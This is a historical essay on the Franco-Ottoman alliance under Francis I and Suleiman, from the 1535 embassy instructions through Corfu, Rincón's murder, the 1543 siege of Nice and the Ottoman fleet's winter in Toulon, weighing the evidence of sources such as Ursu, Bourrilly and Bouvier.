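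### The instructions of February 1535

La Forêt was to see Barbarossa first. The admiral had taken Tunis from its Muslim king, Mulay Hassan, the previous August, and now held it as well as Algiers. Francis proposed to march that summer through the lands of the duke of Savoy, who he said was withholding part of Francis's inheritance, and then attack Genoa by land. Barbarossa would meanwhile raid Corsica, which belonged to Genoa, and other Genoese towns and ships until the Genoese accepted Francis as their lord. Francis would send at least fifty ships to support Barbarossa and keep his fleet supplied, a valuable offer because galleys had to restock often.

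*No great glory in chasing a pirate*, an article about the manipulation of news in 1535, points out that La Forêt was to treat Barbarossa both as a king in his own right and as the sultan's representative. Duprat therefore gave Barbarossa his own reason to help. If Genoa were in French hands, Francis could help him defend Tunis and Algiers. Francis also promised to be grateful, as far as the Christian faith allowed.

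It is hard to say how independent Barbarossa was. Türkçelik (2020), in *The Best-Kept Secret in the Mediterranean*, compared Ottoman chroniclers' accounts of the conquest of Tunis and found that they contradict each other on whether Suleiman had approved it. No Ottoman source from the time contains an explicit order for the conquest. Charles was convinced that the fleet had come west in 1534 to take Genoa for Francis. If he was right, Barbarossa had already shown that he might go elsewhere, since he raided the coasts of Italy and Sardinia and then sailed to Africa.

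La Forêt was to begin by proposing a general peace to Suleiman. Charles could join it if he gave Francis Milan, Asti, Genoa and sovereignty over Flanders and Artois, and left Zapolya in possession of Hungary. Duprat can hardly have expected Charles to accept. If he refused, Suleiman was to give Francis a million in gold and order Barbarossa to attack Sicily and Sardinia.

Barbarossa would then install a king in Sicily chosen by La Forêt. This king would pay Suleiman tribute in return for the money Suleiman provided for the French war. Bourrilly thinks the candidate was Cesare Imperatore, a Sicilian exile who lived on a French pension and travelled with the embassy.

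If Suleiman would not pay, La Forêt was to persuade him to make war himself by land and sea, in Naples and Sicily rather than Hungary. Duprat repeated the king's old argument that an attack through Hungary would unite the German princes behind Charles, as the campaign of 1532 had done, but that they would not mobilize to defend Italy. An army in southern Italy could also work closely with a fleet, and the French and Ottoman fleets together could cut the sea route from Spain.

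The argument was sound, but it suited France much better than the Ottomans. Nearly everything Francis wanted was in Italy, and an Ottoman army in Naples would draw Charles's troops away from Milan. Suleiman could march to Hungary from land he already held, but to invade Italy he had to carry men, horses and guns across the mouth of the Adriatic and keep them supplied by sea.

### The sultan's money

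There is no evidence that Suleiman ever paid the million. The only large payment Ursu can identify is an earlier one, reported in the letters of the dukes of Bavaria, who followed French dealings with the Porte closely. The letters say that the sultan provided 100,000 ducats for a league of France, England and German princes against Charles. In 1534 one of the princes, the landgrave of Hesse, came to terms with the Habsburgs, and Francis kept the money for his own affairs.

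The same correspondence helps explain why Duprat asked for so much. In the spring of 1534 one of Zapolya's envoys, who had been in Constantinople, told the dukes that Suleiman was afraid Francis would make peace with Charles while he himself was away fighting Persia. The envoy said the French knew this and meant to use it to get a large sum from Suleiman. His account is second-hand, but Duprat's request ten months later fits it well.

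Ursu thinks Francis very likely received more money, though he cannot identify a second payment. This is possible, but Habsburg and Venetian agents watched the embassies closely and would have been eager to report one. In 1538 Suleiman gave money and food to about a dozen French galleys that had wintered in the Levant. This help is better documented, but it paid only for the ships' upkeep.

### Charles takes Tunis

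The plan for 1535 was out of date before La Forêt reached Constantinople. Suleiman was away fighting Persia until the end of the year, and Charles used his absence to prepare an expedition against Tunis.

Charles also asked Francis for galleys, expecting a refusal that would embarrass the French king. The French ambassador answered that Francis had only a few and needed them to defend his kingdom against the Turks. Charles reported this answer on 26 February, fifteen days after Duprat had promised Barbarossa at least fifty ships. Charles then asked only that France not interfere, and Anne de Montmorency, the king's leading general, promised that it would not. As Ursu says, attacking Charles during a campaign to free Christian captives would have made Francis an outcast in Europe.

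Francis secretly gave Barbarossa some help. On his way east, La Forêt told Barbarossa what he knew of Charles's preparations and advised him to strengthen his ports, especially La Goulette, the fortress that guarded Tunis. Charles still captured La Goulette on 14 July and Tunis within days, freed nearly 10,000 Christians and restored Mulay Hassan as his vassal. Barbarossa escaped and soon afterwards raided Mahón on the Spanish island of Minorca, but he had lost the base nearest to Sicily and Sardinia.

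The defeat seems to have mattered less in Constantinople than in Paris. Türkçelik found that Ottoman chroniclers gave it little space and avoided linking the sultan's name to it. Suleiman had conquered Baghdad on the same eastern campaign, which brought him far more prestige, and the Ottomans had only recently begun to see the western Mediterranean as one of their own theatres of war.

French neutrality was harder to overlook. One of Ferdinand's envoys reported in 1537 that Suleiman had asked the French ambassador how he could trust a king who always claimed to be the defender of the Christian religion. The envoy added that the ambassador responded by promising more than Francis could deliver. Ursu combines the two remarks into a single complaint by the sultan, which the Latin text does not support. Suleiman's question was reasonable, though the envoy had reason to exaggerate a quarrel between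 his master's enemies.

The same envoy heard that Francis had offered to send one of his sons to the Porte as a guarantee. In another account, Suleiman asked for a son and Francis politely declined. The second account is much more plausible, because two of Francis's sons had already been held hostage in Spain.

### The late fleet of 1536

In November 1535 the duke of Milan died without an heir, which reopened the question of who would rule the duchy, the one Francis cared about most. Charles kept Francis occupied with talks about Milan while moving north through Italy and arming. In February 1536, a year late, Francis carried out the first step of Duprat's plan by invading Savoy and Piedmont.

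That winter La Forêt and the sultan's ministers almost certainly agreed on a new plan, but no document sets it out. Ursu relies on Italian historians who wrote after the event. They say that Suleiman was to cross from Albania and invade the kingdom of Naples while Francis attacked Lombardy, the region around Milan, and that the French fleet was to join Barbarossa's. The Ottoman preparations fit their account.

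The Ottomans started too late to launch a joint attack on Italy in 1536. In mid-June Barbarossa was still gathering his fleet at Negroponte, in Greece. He had 60 galleys and 35 to 40 smaller oared vessels, but another 30 galleys had not arrived, and the flat-bottomed boats for carrying horses were still under construction on the Albanian coast. By August Charles was in Provence with an army. Montmorency's tactics, along with constant skirmishing and disease, defeated him without any Ottoman help, and on 23 September he recrossed the river Var with about half his men.

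Barbarossa had landed in Calabria, the toe of Italy, at the start of September. He sacked and burned one fortified town, then left almost at once. A French agent, Jean de Monluc, had set out from Rome on 6 August to tell him what the king wanted. In Monluc's account, Barbarossa held a council on whether to turn back, found that he had only 36 ships, and asked Monluc to make his excuses to the king. He then took Monluc to Constantinople to see the preparations for the following year.

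Francis had an enemy army in Provence, so his message was more likely a request for help than for delay. Ursu guesses that he asked to postpone the expedition, and takes this as another example of his indecision. That does not fit Monluc's words very well, since Barbarossa would have had no need to excuse himself for doing what Francis asked. The Ottomans were therefore mainly responsible for the failure of 1536, though the sultan had been home for only a few months and Barbarossa had lost Tunis the summer before.

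A few French galleys and ships from Algiers seem to have worked together off the Spanish coast that autumn. Popular accounts that put Barbarossa at Marseille by the end of the year must be wrong, because he was on his way to Constantinople with Monluc.

### The campaign of 1537

The preparations for 1537 were enormous and no secret at all. Suleiman went to the arsenal and the gun foundry twice a day to hurry the work along. La Forêt wrote from Edirne early in the year that children in the streets were saying the attack on Italy was aimed at the emperor. The two allies then spent the year as follows:

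| 1537 | Ottoman forces | French forces |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | The fleet leaves Constantinople on 13 May and Suleiman on 17 May | Francis campaigns in Artois and Picardy, in the north |
| July | Suleiman reaches Vlorë, in Albania, on 12 July; troops land in Apulia later in the month | The fleet stays at Marseille; Charles's troops retake most of Piedmont |
| August | Suleiman leaves Vlorë on 19 August; his troops land on Corfu on 27 August | Twelve galleys leave Marseille on 15 August |
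| September | Suleiman orders the end of the siege of Corfu on 11 September and leaves on 15 September | The galleys reach Corfu on 10 September |
| October | Suleiman is on his way home | Francis crosses into Piedmont late in the month |

The French army was therefore absent from Lombardy throughout the Ottoman campaign. Bourrilly attributes this to the need to keep Venice neutral. The Venetians wanted neither Francis nor Charles as a neighbour in Milan, so Francis left only enough troops in Piedmont to hold it and fought in the north. Ursu blames Montmorency, who preferred an understanding with Charles and persuaded the king to break his agreement with the sultan. Both explanations may be right.

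On 7 March Francis's ambassadors in Venice warned him that people all over Italy expected him to fight only in Flanders, and that La Forêt's letters showed Suleiman was already becoming suspicious. Early in July La Forêt brought the sultan's ministers a letter that Francis had written on 1 June, just after returning from Picardy. La Forêt thought it settled their doubts about whether the king would persevere. Charles understood the situation better. He saw that the French fleet was not leaving Marseille and concluded that his enemies would again fail to combine. He concerned himself with Spain's ports and the Pyrenees, and left Italy to Doria's judgment.

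Doria sailed to Messina with 26 galleys and won a skirmish, but he lost so many men that he had to stay there for repairs. This left the crossing open. The Ottomans captured Castro, south of Otranto, laid siege to Otranto itself and raided the coast. They could have achieved much more, since the viceroy of Sicily had only 10,000 men and no money to pay them. Then Suleiman called off the invasion and turned against Venice.

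### The turn against Corfu

Venice was neutral, but it had a large fleet at the mouth of the Adriatic, close to a larger Ottoman one. Antonio Longo, a Venetian whose memoir Ursu printed, describes a series of clashes between the two sides. A Venetian galley sank an Ottoman supply ship that would not lower its sails. The sultan sent his interpreter, Yunus Bey, to complain, and other Venetian galleys chased Yunus Bey's ships ashore. Next, a Venetian commander attacked one of Barbarossa's galleys, thinking it was a corsair, and killed every Turk on board. Finally, a storm blew the Venetian fleet into the Ottoman one at night, and the Ottomans captured four galleys. Doria then let compromising letters from the Venetian commander fall into Suleiman's hands.

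The French had helped to create this quarrel, although it ruined their plan. At their request, Suleiman had sent Yunus Bey to Venice in January to invite the republic into a league against Charles. The Venetians answered evasively, and Suleiman took it badly. According to Ursu, La Forêt had also told the Ottomans that Venice was behind Charles's attack on Tunis. By July La Forêt was working hard to prevent a war, but he still advised the ministers to be "ung peu royde" ("a little stiff") with the new Venetian representative. He wanted Suleiman to frighten Venice without attacking it, a delicate request when the sultan's whole army was on the coast opposite Italy. In August La Forêt fell ill and could do no more.

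Suleiman probably brought far fewer men to Albania than the 300,000 given in popular accounts. Estimates from the time are lower, and even those are probably far too high. Longo gives 200,000 men and 400 vessels of all kinds, and a merchant who had seen part of the army near Skopje guessed 250,000 horsemen. At a kilogram of bread each, 300,000 men would eat 300 tonnes a day, and the horses would need fodder as well. La Forêt called Vlorë a poor, small and unhealthy place, and the supply ships from Constantinople were late for lack of wind.

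Longo's figures for Corfu are more believable. He was on the Venetian side, but a writer who wanted to impress would probably have given larger numbers. He says that the Ottomans landed 25,000 men and thirty guns against a garrison of 1,500 soldiers, 1,500 islanders and the crews of four galleys. The Ottomans burned the town outside the walls, cut down the olive trees and carried off 7,000 people.

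### Saint-Blancard's cruise

The twelve French galleys that reached Corfu on 10 September belonged to the baron de Saint-Blancard. He was an odd choice to sail with Barbarossa, because he had destroyed a Turkish corsair's fleet with the help of the Knights of Rhodes about fifteen years earlier. Marillac was on board, returning from a visit to the French court. La Forêt had died a day or so before they arrived.

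Suleiman gave them a splendid welcome and called a council. The next day he ordered an end to the siege. Bourrilly presents this as the outcome of the talks, but it may have been a coincidence. Longo attributes the decision to the strength of the fortress and its garrison, days of torrential rain, and trouble on the Persian border. Ursu also thinks Suleiman had already realised he could not take the fortress.

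Saint-Blancard asked for a hundred galleys to raid Apulia, Sicily, the coast of Naples and Spain, but Suleiman refused. Saint-Blancard had brought only twelve galleys, although Francis had offered at least fifty ships two years before. It was also mid-September by then, and the galley season was nearly over.

Saint-Blancard tried to go home, but storms drove him back to Greece. He spent the winter in the Levant, where his position was awkward because Barbarossa was sacking Venetian islands in the Aegean and Francis was not at war with Venice. When Saint-Blancard heard where Barbarossa was going, he took the mainland route to avoid joining the attacks, and sheltered at Chios. Early in 1538 he went to Constantinople for food and money, which Suleiman gave him along with robes of honour. He left on 11 April and reached France in June. The voyage showed that the sultan would look after French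 ships, but it did no noticeable harm to Charles.

### Who let down whom

Both partners could complain. The French could say that Barbarossa came too late in 1536, and that in 1537 Suleiman abandoned Italy within weeks to attack a neutral state. Suleiman's grandfather, Bayezid II, had already wanted Corfu. Marillac, who came to know the sultan well, wrote in 1541 that Francis should not rely on any promise from Suleiman unless it was entirely to Suleiman's own advantage or he had no choice.

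The Ottoman case against Francis is that he stood aside while Charles took Tunis, and two years later kept his army in the north and his fleet in port. Some later French writers accepted this. According to one manuscript history of French treaties, Suleiman went home indignant because the king had broken his word and was fighting in Flanders. Another French account says that the Ottoman army withdrew because it did not find the food and other things La Forêt had promised. Both accounts get other details wrong, but French writers had no obvious reason to invent a French failure.

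Bourrilly and Ursu, though both sympathetic to the alliance, put most of the blame on Francis and on Montmorency's party at court. They are right about 1537, when Suleiman brought his main army and fleet to the agreed front while there was still time to fight, but Francis sent twelve galleys after the landing and an army after the sultan had left. Even so, a French army in Lombardy might not have kept Suleiman in Italy, because the clashes at sea would probably have happened anyway and he had more to gain from a Venetian island than from helping Francis take Milan.

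Francis recovered most of Piedmont that autumn, and an Ottoman force destroyed one of Ferdinand's armies in Hungary, but neither victory was part of a common plan. The attack on Corfu also led Venice to side with Charles. In February 1538 Charles, the pope and the Venetians announced a league against the Ottomans, and four months later Francis made a truce with Charles.

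## The missed campaign of 1542 and the siege of Nice in 1543

After the truce of 1538, Francis hoped that Charles would give him Milan. In October 1540 Charles gave the duchy to his son Philip instead, and Francis turned back to the sultan. His ambassador to Suleiman was now Antonio Rincón, the Castilian who had failed to keep Suleiman out of Hungary in 1532. Rincón left Constantinople in November 1540 to arrange a joint war. His murder began a delay, and French and Ottoman forces did not besiege a town together until August 1543.

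### The killing of Rincón

Rincón reached the French court on 5 March 1541, by way of Venice and Switzerland. He left Venice with three hundred armed men. He needed the escort because Ottoman ministers had told Hieronymus Laski, Ferdinand's envoy in Constantinople, why he was going to France, and Habsburg agents were watching the roads.

Francis had meanwhile asked Suleiman for two hundred galleys and offered to pay for half of them. Ursu found in Laski's reports that Suleiman would not answer until Rincón returned, and that he told Barbarossa to stop fitting out the fleet until then. The negotiation therefore depended on Rincón's safe return. In France, Rincón's party was winning, and Montmorency, its main opponent, fell from power in June.

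Rincón had set out again on 8 May with Cesare Fregoso, an Italian captain whom Francis was sending to Venice. They chose the short road through Lombardy, which Charles held. Guillaume du Bellay, the French governor of Piedmont, knew from his spies that an ambush was waiting and begged them to go by the Alps. Rincón was willing, but Fregoso refused. Du Bellay did persuade them to leave their papers with him. On 3 July armed men in two boats, sent by the marquis del Vasto, Charles's governor of Milan, caught them on the river Po near the mouth of the Ticino and killed them both. Nobody found the bodies until October, so for three months the French thought the two men might be prisoners.

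Rodríguez-Salgado's *A masterclass in justification* describes how Charles and his officials denied all knowledge of the attack. They also argued that the two men had neither accreditation nor a safe-conduct, and that the truce could not protect people who were arranging an attack by the common enemy of Christendom. When del Vasto wanted to publish his own defence, Charles's chief minister, Granvelle, tried to stop him, partly because it might raise questions about how much the emperor knew. Henry VIII told the French ambassador that Charles had been offering a large reward for Rincón for two or three years. Charles clearly wanted Rincón caught, but none of this proves that he ordered the killing.

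The other courts reacted according to their interests:

- Pope Paul III condemned the attack as a danger to all diplomats and secretly proposed a league against Charles to the Venetians.
- The Venetians said it was none of their business. Charles's ambassador in Venice reported with some relish that his French colleague had fainted behind a chest at the news, and that the Venetians had laughed.
- Henry VIII would only call it "fort estrange" ("very strange"), and pointed out that Rincón was a Spaniard who had rebelled against his king.
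- Suleiman had Laski locked up, apparently at Belgrade, and threatened to lay waste Habsburg lands in revenge.

Francis seized the archbishop of Valencia and some Spanish nobles who were crossing France with safe-conducts, violating the rights of travellers that he claimed to defend. He now had a cause for war but not enough allies, and he waited a year before going to war.

### Algiers and Captain Polin

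The French ambassador in Venice, Guillaume Pellicier, advised the king to choose a successor who was old enough to command respect, quick to invent an answer, able to speak Italian and, above all, well supplied with money and presents. Francis chose Antoine Escalin des Aimars, known as Captain Polin, a soldier whom du Bellay recommended. In the popular story, Polin was a poor shepherd boy who ran off to the wars with a corporal. Bouvier, in *Antoine Escalin des Aimars*, argues that he came from a family of local notables, and traces the popular story to the memoirs of Brantôme, who often relied on court gossip.

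Polin found Suleiman near Buda in September 1541, just after the sultan had taken the Hungarian capital. He presented silver plate weighing about six hundred pounds and asked for a large fleet for the following summer. Suleiman put off his answer until he was back in Constantinople in November.

By then Charles had suffered a disaster of his own, in an expedition he led against Algiers that autumn. Francis promised the pope that he would stay neutral, as he had done over Tunis in 1535, and once again his agents kept Barbarossa informed of the fleet's movements. A storm caught Charles's ships off the African coast. Ursu writes that it destroyed nearly all of them, which is probably an exaggeration, since Charles and much of his army got home. The expedition was still the worst defeat he had suffered at sea. His enemies said for the rest of his life that he had gone to Africa to avoid meeting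 Suleiman in Hungary.

The news encouraged both allies. Suleiman offered a hundred galleys, for use against Genoa or Apulia, and a loan in gold. Polin brought the offer to the French court on 8 March 1542, and Francis sent him back with full powers to conclude an agreement. These powers must date from 16 March 1542, since Rincón was still alive and in charge of the business in March 1541. The document and Bouvier both give the year as 1541, but that is an old-style date, like the one on La Forêt's articles.

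Polin later summarised the terms in papers he prepared in 1551, while on trial for his part in massacring religious dissenters in Provence. He wanted to show the judges how well he had served the crown. According to him, Suleiman was to lead an army into Hungary in person and send 150 galleys, thirty smaller oared vessels and artillery for use on land. Francis was to invade the Low Countries and send a fleet from the Atlantic against Spain. In the Mediterranean he would supply forty galleys, twenty sailing ships and a strong army to support the Ottoman fleet.

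In the clause on supplies, Francis promised to have food and munitions waiting at Antibes or the islands of Hyères, so that the Ottomans would only have to restock and begin, "pour ne perdre le temps" ("so as to lose no time"). He broke this clause more plainly than any other.

### War without the fleet

When Polin returned to Constantinople in the spring of 1542, he found Suleiman cooler. The sultan remembered the truce of 1538 and asked what would become of his fleet if Francis made peace with Charles while it was in the west, or if it ran out of food there. Polin answered that his master's word was infallible, and that if he had a hundred lives he would pledge them all as hostages. The sultan was right to ask, since his fleet ran short of food in 1543 and Francis made a separate peace the year after.

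On 10 July 1542 Francis declared war without waiting for the Ottomans. This astonished Charles's commanders, who had assumed Francis was too weak to start alone. Rodríguez-Salgado explains the timing convincingly. Charles had promised the German princes he would lead their army against Suleiman in Hungary. Once Charles was there, Francis could not attack him without alienating his Protestant allies in Germany and losing any chance of an alliance with the pope or Venice. Francis had to strike before Charles left or put off the war indefinitely. He said later that he had wanted to prove he could fight without help.

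French armies invaded the Low Countries and northern Spain that summer. Charles's troops drove back the invasion of the Low Countries. In Spain, the French besieged Perpignan, the fortress at the eastern end of the Pyrenees, but had to give up. Perpignan is only a few miles from the coast, so a large galley fleet could have hindered Spanish reinforcements and supplies, but Barbarossa's galleys stayed at home throughout.

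In *Allies with the Infidel*, Isom-Verhaaren (2011) argues that it was already too late to organise a joint campaign for 1542, and Rodríguez-Salgado agrees. The dates support them. Polin was still in Venice on 10 April, with the final terms unsettled, and the Ottomans could hardly have fitted out 150 galleys and sent them to Spain by August. Suleiman therefore deserves little of the blame, and less than del Vasto's boatmen, since without the ambush Rincón would have been back at the Porte in the summer of 1541, with time to plan for the next year.

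### Barbarossa's voyage west

Suleiman did send the fleet in 1543. In an April letter, he told Francis that he had granted it at Polin's request and had ordered Barbarossa to follow the king's instructions. He wanted the fleet back by the same season the next year, and he warned Francis not to let Charles trick him again with talk of peace. He then set off for Hungary with his army.

Historians disagree about when the fleet left. Ursu says April and Bouvier mid-March, and both rely on Polin's trial papers. But a letter written at Corfu in June gives 16 May, and another from that summer implies much the same date. Letters from a few weeks after the event seem better evidence than a defendant's account from eight years later. The fleet may also have left Constantinople some time before it left Ottoman waters.

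The fleet was short of food during the voyage. People in the towns along the coast of southern Italy had either shut their gates or fled, so the crews landed every day to take what food they could. They sacked Reggio in Calabria. Polin says that the troops nearly mutinied several times because there was so little plunder, and that he calmed them by describing the welcome and the booty that awaited them in France. Ursu suspects him of exaggerating.

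On 29 June the fleet anchored off Ostia, at the mouth of the Tiber, and people in Rome prepared to flee. Polin wrote to the city's governor that the sultan had sent Barbarossa against the enemies of France, not its friends, and that the pope's lands were safe. Barbarossa left those lands alone. He sometimes bullied Polin, but he obeyed his orders about whom to spare, even when his men were short of food.

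The fleet reached the island of Saint-Honorat, off Cannes, on 5 July, but nothing was ready for it. Polin admits this, and Pierre de Lambert, a Savoyard whose account of the siege Ursu considers the best source, also reports it. Since the two men were on opposite sides, there is little reason to doubt them. Lambert adds that the Turks threatened more than once to chain Polin up in one of their galleys or throw him into the sea.

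Polin, whom Barbarossa had given fifteen days, hurried to the king at Marolles. Meanwhile the count of Enghien, who commanded the French fleet, received Barbarossa splendidly at Marseille and gave him a silver service and a sword of honour. Ursu remarks that Francis had ordered festivities for his guests but had forgotten to order food or make a plan. Bouvier thinks that the king had only half expected the fleet to come. That was understandable after the missed campaign of 1542, but Suleiman had written in April that the fleet was coming.

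### How many galleys?

The numbers in modern accounts vary considerably. Some writers report the forces the allies promised for 1542 as the forces they sent, and others count smaller vessels together with full-sized galleys.

| Fleet | Figure | Where it comes from | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman | 150 galleys and 30 smaller vessels | Polin's terms for 1542 | Ships promised |
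| Ottoman | 110 | Polin's papers and du Bellay's memoirs | Full-sized galleys that sailed in 1543 |
| Ottoman | 180 | Badat, a chronicler in Nice | Everything with oars, perhaps with some French ships |
| French | 40 galleys and 20 sailing ships | Polin's terms for 1542 | Ships promised |
| French | About 50 vessels | Ursu | Galleys and sailing ships together |
| French | 26 galleys and 18 sailing ships | Popular accounts | The ships that joined Barbarossa |

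History Today's *An Ottoman Winter in Toulon* puts the 1542 terms at "more than 100 galleys", which is closer to Suleiman's first offer than to Polin's summary. For the fleet that sailed in 1543, Bouvier prefers 110 to Badat's 180 because Polin travelled with it and was supposed to direct it. But the two figures may both be right. *François Ier et la mer* (2025), a paper from the French military research institute IRSEM, gives 174 "galleys, fustes" (fustes were small, light galleys) and other vessels on 14 October 1543, a few weeks after the siege. If Barbarossa had about 110 large galleys and some sixty smaller vessels, someone watching from the walls of Nice could easily have counted 180.

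Bouvier estimates at least 27,500 men on the Ottoman side, a figure he reached by multiplying 110 galleys by 250 men each, not from a contemporary count. Including the smaller vessels would raise the total, so Ursu's round figure of 30,000 is reasonable. The French contributed about 7,000 soldiers, according to popular accounts, and far fewer galleys than Francis had promised.

### The choice of Nice

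Nice belonged to Charles III, duke of Savoy, who was Francis's uncle and an ally of the emperor. Francis had taken most of the duke's other lands since 1536. Nice was not the obvious target for the largest fleet in the Mediterranean, and Francis had first thought of sending Barbarossa and Enghien to ravage the coast of Spain. When Polin reached Francis in July, the king ordered the two commanders to begin with either Nice or Spain, which suggests that he still had not decided.

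Bouvier concludes that the king settled on Nice at the last moment, partly to keep the angry Ottomans busy away from French towns. He supports this with a mistaken chronology, in which the fleet first headed for Perpignan after a French defeat there in about May 1543, but that defeat happened in 1542. The rest of his argument is sound, and he recognises that Francis's ambition to take Nice was old. In 1533 the governor of Nice was already warning that Francis was preparing fifty galleys to attack it. Shortly before Barbarossa arrived, Enghien also tried to surprise Nice with a few galleys and lost four of them to Doria.

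Most likely, Francis had wanted Nice for years and chose it in a hurry. It was close to his own ports and would give him another way into Italy. Taking it would hurt the duke of Savoy far more than it would hurt Charles. Lambert believed, as a Savoyard naturally would, that the fleet had meant to seize Nice when it first appeared on 5 July, but the ships sailed past, and the French had no army there to help them.

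### The siege

The combined fleet reached Villefranche, the harbour just east of Nice, on 5 August. Polin wrote to the townspeople and asked them to accept Francis as their lord, but they refused. Lambert dates the start of the siege to 10 August, although popular accounts give the 6th. The besiegers bombarded the walls for nearly two weeks. On 22 August the town agreed to surrender, on condition that the Turks did not plunder it, and the French marched in the next day.

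The best-known episode of these two weeks probably never happened. Catherine Ségurane, a washerwoman, is said to have rallied the defenders on 15 August, knocked down an Ottoman standard-bearer with her laundry beater and carried off his flag. Nice celebrates her every 25 November and put up a monument to her in 1923. But nobody has shown that she existed, and Badat, who lived through the siege, does not mention her. Much of her fame is modern, helped by an epic poem of 1808 and a play of 1878. There is better evidence that the townspeople resisted by destroying an important bridge.

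The citadel, on its rock above the town, was a much harder target, and the allies never took it. They were also running out of ammunition. The French had to borrow powder and shot from Barbarossa, whose fleet had sailed the length of the Mediterranean, even though Marseille was only a few days' sail away. Blaise de Monluc, a French soldier who openly defended the alliance, wrote that the Turks despised the French troops and that Barbarossa made stinging remarks, especially about this borrowing. Monluc had no reason to invent something so humiliating to his own side.

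Nobody was clearly in command. Suleiman had told Barbarossa to obey the king, Polin spoke for the king, and Enghien led the French fleet. In practice Barbarossa commanded his own men and Polin bargained with him. Polin's own papers describe threats and even an attempt on his life, so Bouvier is right to reject Brantôme's claim that it was strange and wonderful to see how the Turks obeyed Polin.

On 6 September Barbarossa wrote to the king and his heir that they must send pay and food if they wanted his services, and otherwise asked leave to go home. By then del Vasto, the man behind Rincón's murder, was bringing a relief force with the duke of Savoy, and Doria was carrying some of the troops by sea. Charles had gathered 57 galleys and 40 sailing ships at Genoa. Popular accounts credit Doria with all of them, but there is no good reason to think that the whole fleet went to Nice. The besiegers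 left on 8 September, and del Vasto reached the citadel.

Doria had lost four galleys in a storm that scattered others, and the Ottoman fleet was much larger, but Barbarossa missed the chance to press an attack. The Italian historian Paolo Giovio reports that Barbarossa's officers laughed about it and assumed the two admirals had an understanding. Ursu is inclined to believe them, and quotes a saying that one crow does not peck out another's eyes. That saying comes from a letter of 1539, so it proves only that the rumour was older than the siege.

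Barbarossa was certainly in contact with Doria. He told Polin that he was leading the Habsburgs on, hoping to trick them. Polin did not expect him to change sides, but admitted to Francis that nobody could be sure, because the corsairs went wherever they saw a profit. A simpler explanation is that Barbarossa was short of food, his men wanted their pay, and he had little reason to risk the sultan's fleet for an ally who had prepared so badly.

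### Who sacked the town?

In many popular accounts, Barbarossa's men plundered and burned Nice on their last night and carried off 5,000 captives. Ursu writes only that the besiegers sacked the town before they left. According to the memoirs of the French marshal Vieilleville, however, French commanders did not trust their allies and sent them back to their galleys before entering the town. In the memoirs, the French later sacked and burned it in breach of the surrender terms, when Barbarossa was already far away, and blamed him to save the honour of France. Spanish accounts also accuse the French.

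Vieilleville's secretary wrote the memoirs long afterwards, and they are not always reliable. A Spaniard might also have enjoyed accusing the Most Christian King of burning a Christian town. But the memoirs are a French source accusing French troops, so they deserve some weight and probably describe at least part of what happened. Bouvier accepts that the Ottomans left Nice without booty, which would help explain their mood.

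The figure of 5,000 captives is doubtful for the same reason. The Ottomans certainly took prisoners at Villefranche and sent them east, though Habsburg galleys are said to have intercepted the ships. But the Ottomans could hardly have taken thousands from the town if the French were keeping them out. Neither Ursu nor Bouvier gives a figure for captives or the dead on either side.

### The Ottoman verdict

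The Ottomans regarded the campaign as a favour to France because Barbarossa had come at the French king's request, a point Isom-Verhaaren emphasises. They seem to have complained much less about fighting beside Christians than about the food, the gunpowder and the wasted season.

Suleiman's opinion is harder to establish. Polin visited him in August 1544 and received letters that, by his account, approved of everything done with the fleet. But Polin had hurried ahead of Barbarossa to tell the story first. In November 1545, after Barbarossa had come home and Francis had made peace, Charles's envoy in Constantinople heard the Turks reproach the French for not knowing how to use such a good fleet. The envoy was glad to pass this on, but the complaint matches what Monluc and Lambert had seen. Rodríguez-Salgado thinks the sultan was right to feel his resources had been wasted.

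Francis still wanted Barbarossa's fleet to resume the campaign in the spring. He first suggested that the Ottomans winter at Villefranche, where they could threaten Nice. Barbarossa refused because he would have had to fight off Doria for months. On 8 September, the day the siege ended, the king signed an order for most of Toulon's residents to leave their homes and make room for Barbarossa.

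## The Ottoman fleet's winter in Toulon

When Barbarossa gave up the siege of Nice on 8 September 1543, it was too late in the year to start another operation and almost too late to go home. His fleet had taken about seven weeks to come west that summer, so it could not have reached Constantinople before the end of October, when galleys normally stayed in port. If it had then set out again in May, Francis could not have used it until July, whereas from a harbour in Provence it could begin operations in April.

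Barbarossa did not agree at once. He proposed to wait at the islands of Hyères, near Toulon, until he was sure that Francis would feed his men through the winter and support him with a strong army in the spring. Polin went to court again and brought back a bargain, which is recorded in his trial papers, printed in part by Bouvier. Francis would supply the crews' biscuit, and Barbarossa would pay for it later. In the spring the French army would be so strong that Barbarossa would only have to hold the sea. Francis would then send a force to help him recover Tunis, which Charles had taken from him in 1535. The king left the size of that force blank for Polin to fill in.

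Bouvier thinks the promise of Tunis persuaded Barbarossa to winter in Toulon. It probably did tempt him, but by October he also had few other places to go.

### The evacuation

Francis had offered Barbarossa the use of Toulon as early as 1537. His order of 8 September 1543 told the residents to leave at once with their belongings, on pain of hanging. Gamm, in *Wintering in Toulon*, quotes instructions to lodge Barbarossa with "30,000 combatants". Francis did not want the townspeople living alongside the Turks in case this led to trouble. He exempted heads of households and essential craftsmen, so those who had to leave were mostly women, children and other dependants. The town's general council met eight days after the order, and Forget (1965) wrote a short study of that meeting in *Notes et documents*.

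Toulon still had a working town government that winter. On 14 November the council met in the refectory of the Dominican friary to hear about a visit that the consuls, the town's chief magistrates, had just made to Polin. They had complained that the strangers were eating the olive trees every day and causing damage "in several other ways", which they did not specify. Polin went to court with a deputation from the town. On 21 December Francis exempted Toulon from the hearth tax for ten years.

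A year later the king described the town as "si stérile" ("so barren") that its people could not feed anyone else. Bouvier treats this as a result of the wintering. The army may have eaten the town's food, but the phrase could equally describe poor soil.

### Biscuit and pay

According to Polin, the French supplied 105,960 quintals of biscuit and bread between October and the spring. A quintal was a hundred pounds, so this was between 4,000 and 5,000 tonnes, depending on which pound his clerks used. He put the total at 193,400 quintals for the year to October 1544, including stores for the voyage home.

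These figures offer a rough check on the size of the force. Polin gives the daily ration as 32 ounces of biscuit per man. At that rate, the winter's supply would have fed about 29,000 men for six months or 25,000 for seven. The usual figure of 30,000 is therefore believable, though Polin may have worked out the quantities from the number of men he was supposed to feed. Forty galleys were away for part of the winter, so the men were not all in Toulon the whole time. Toulon was a small port, so many of those who stayed must have slept on board or in camps outside the walls.

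The region could not supply so much grain. On 1 December Francis demanded a loan of wheat from Lyon, some 300 kilometres to the north. The quantity was so large that a merchant, Antoine Vincent, settled the demand with 6,000 livres in cash instead. When biscuit from Marseille began to spoil, Barbarossa asked for wheat so that his men could bake their own in Toulon, and the French agreed.

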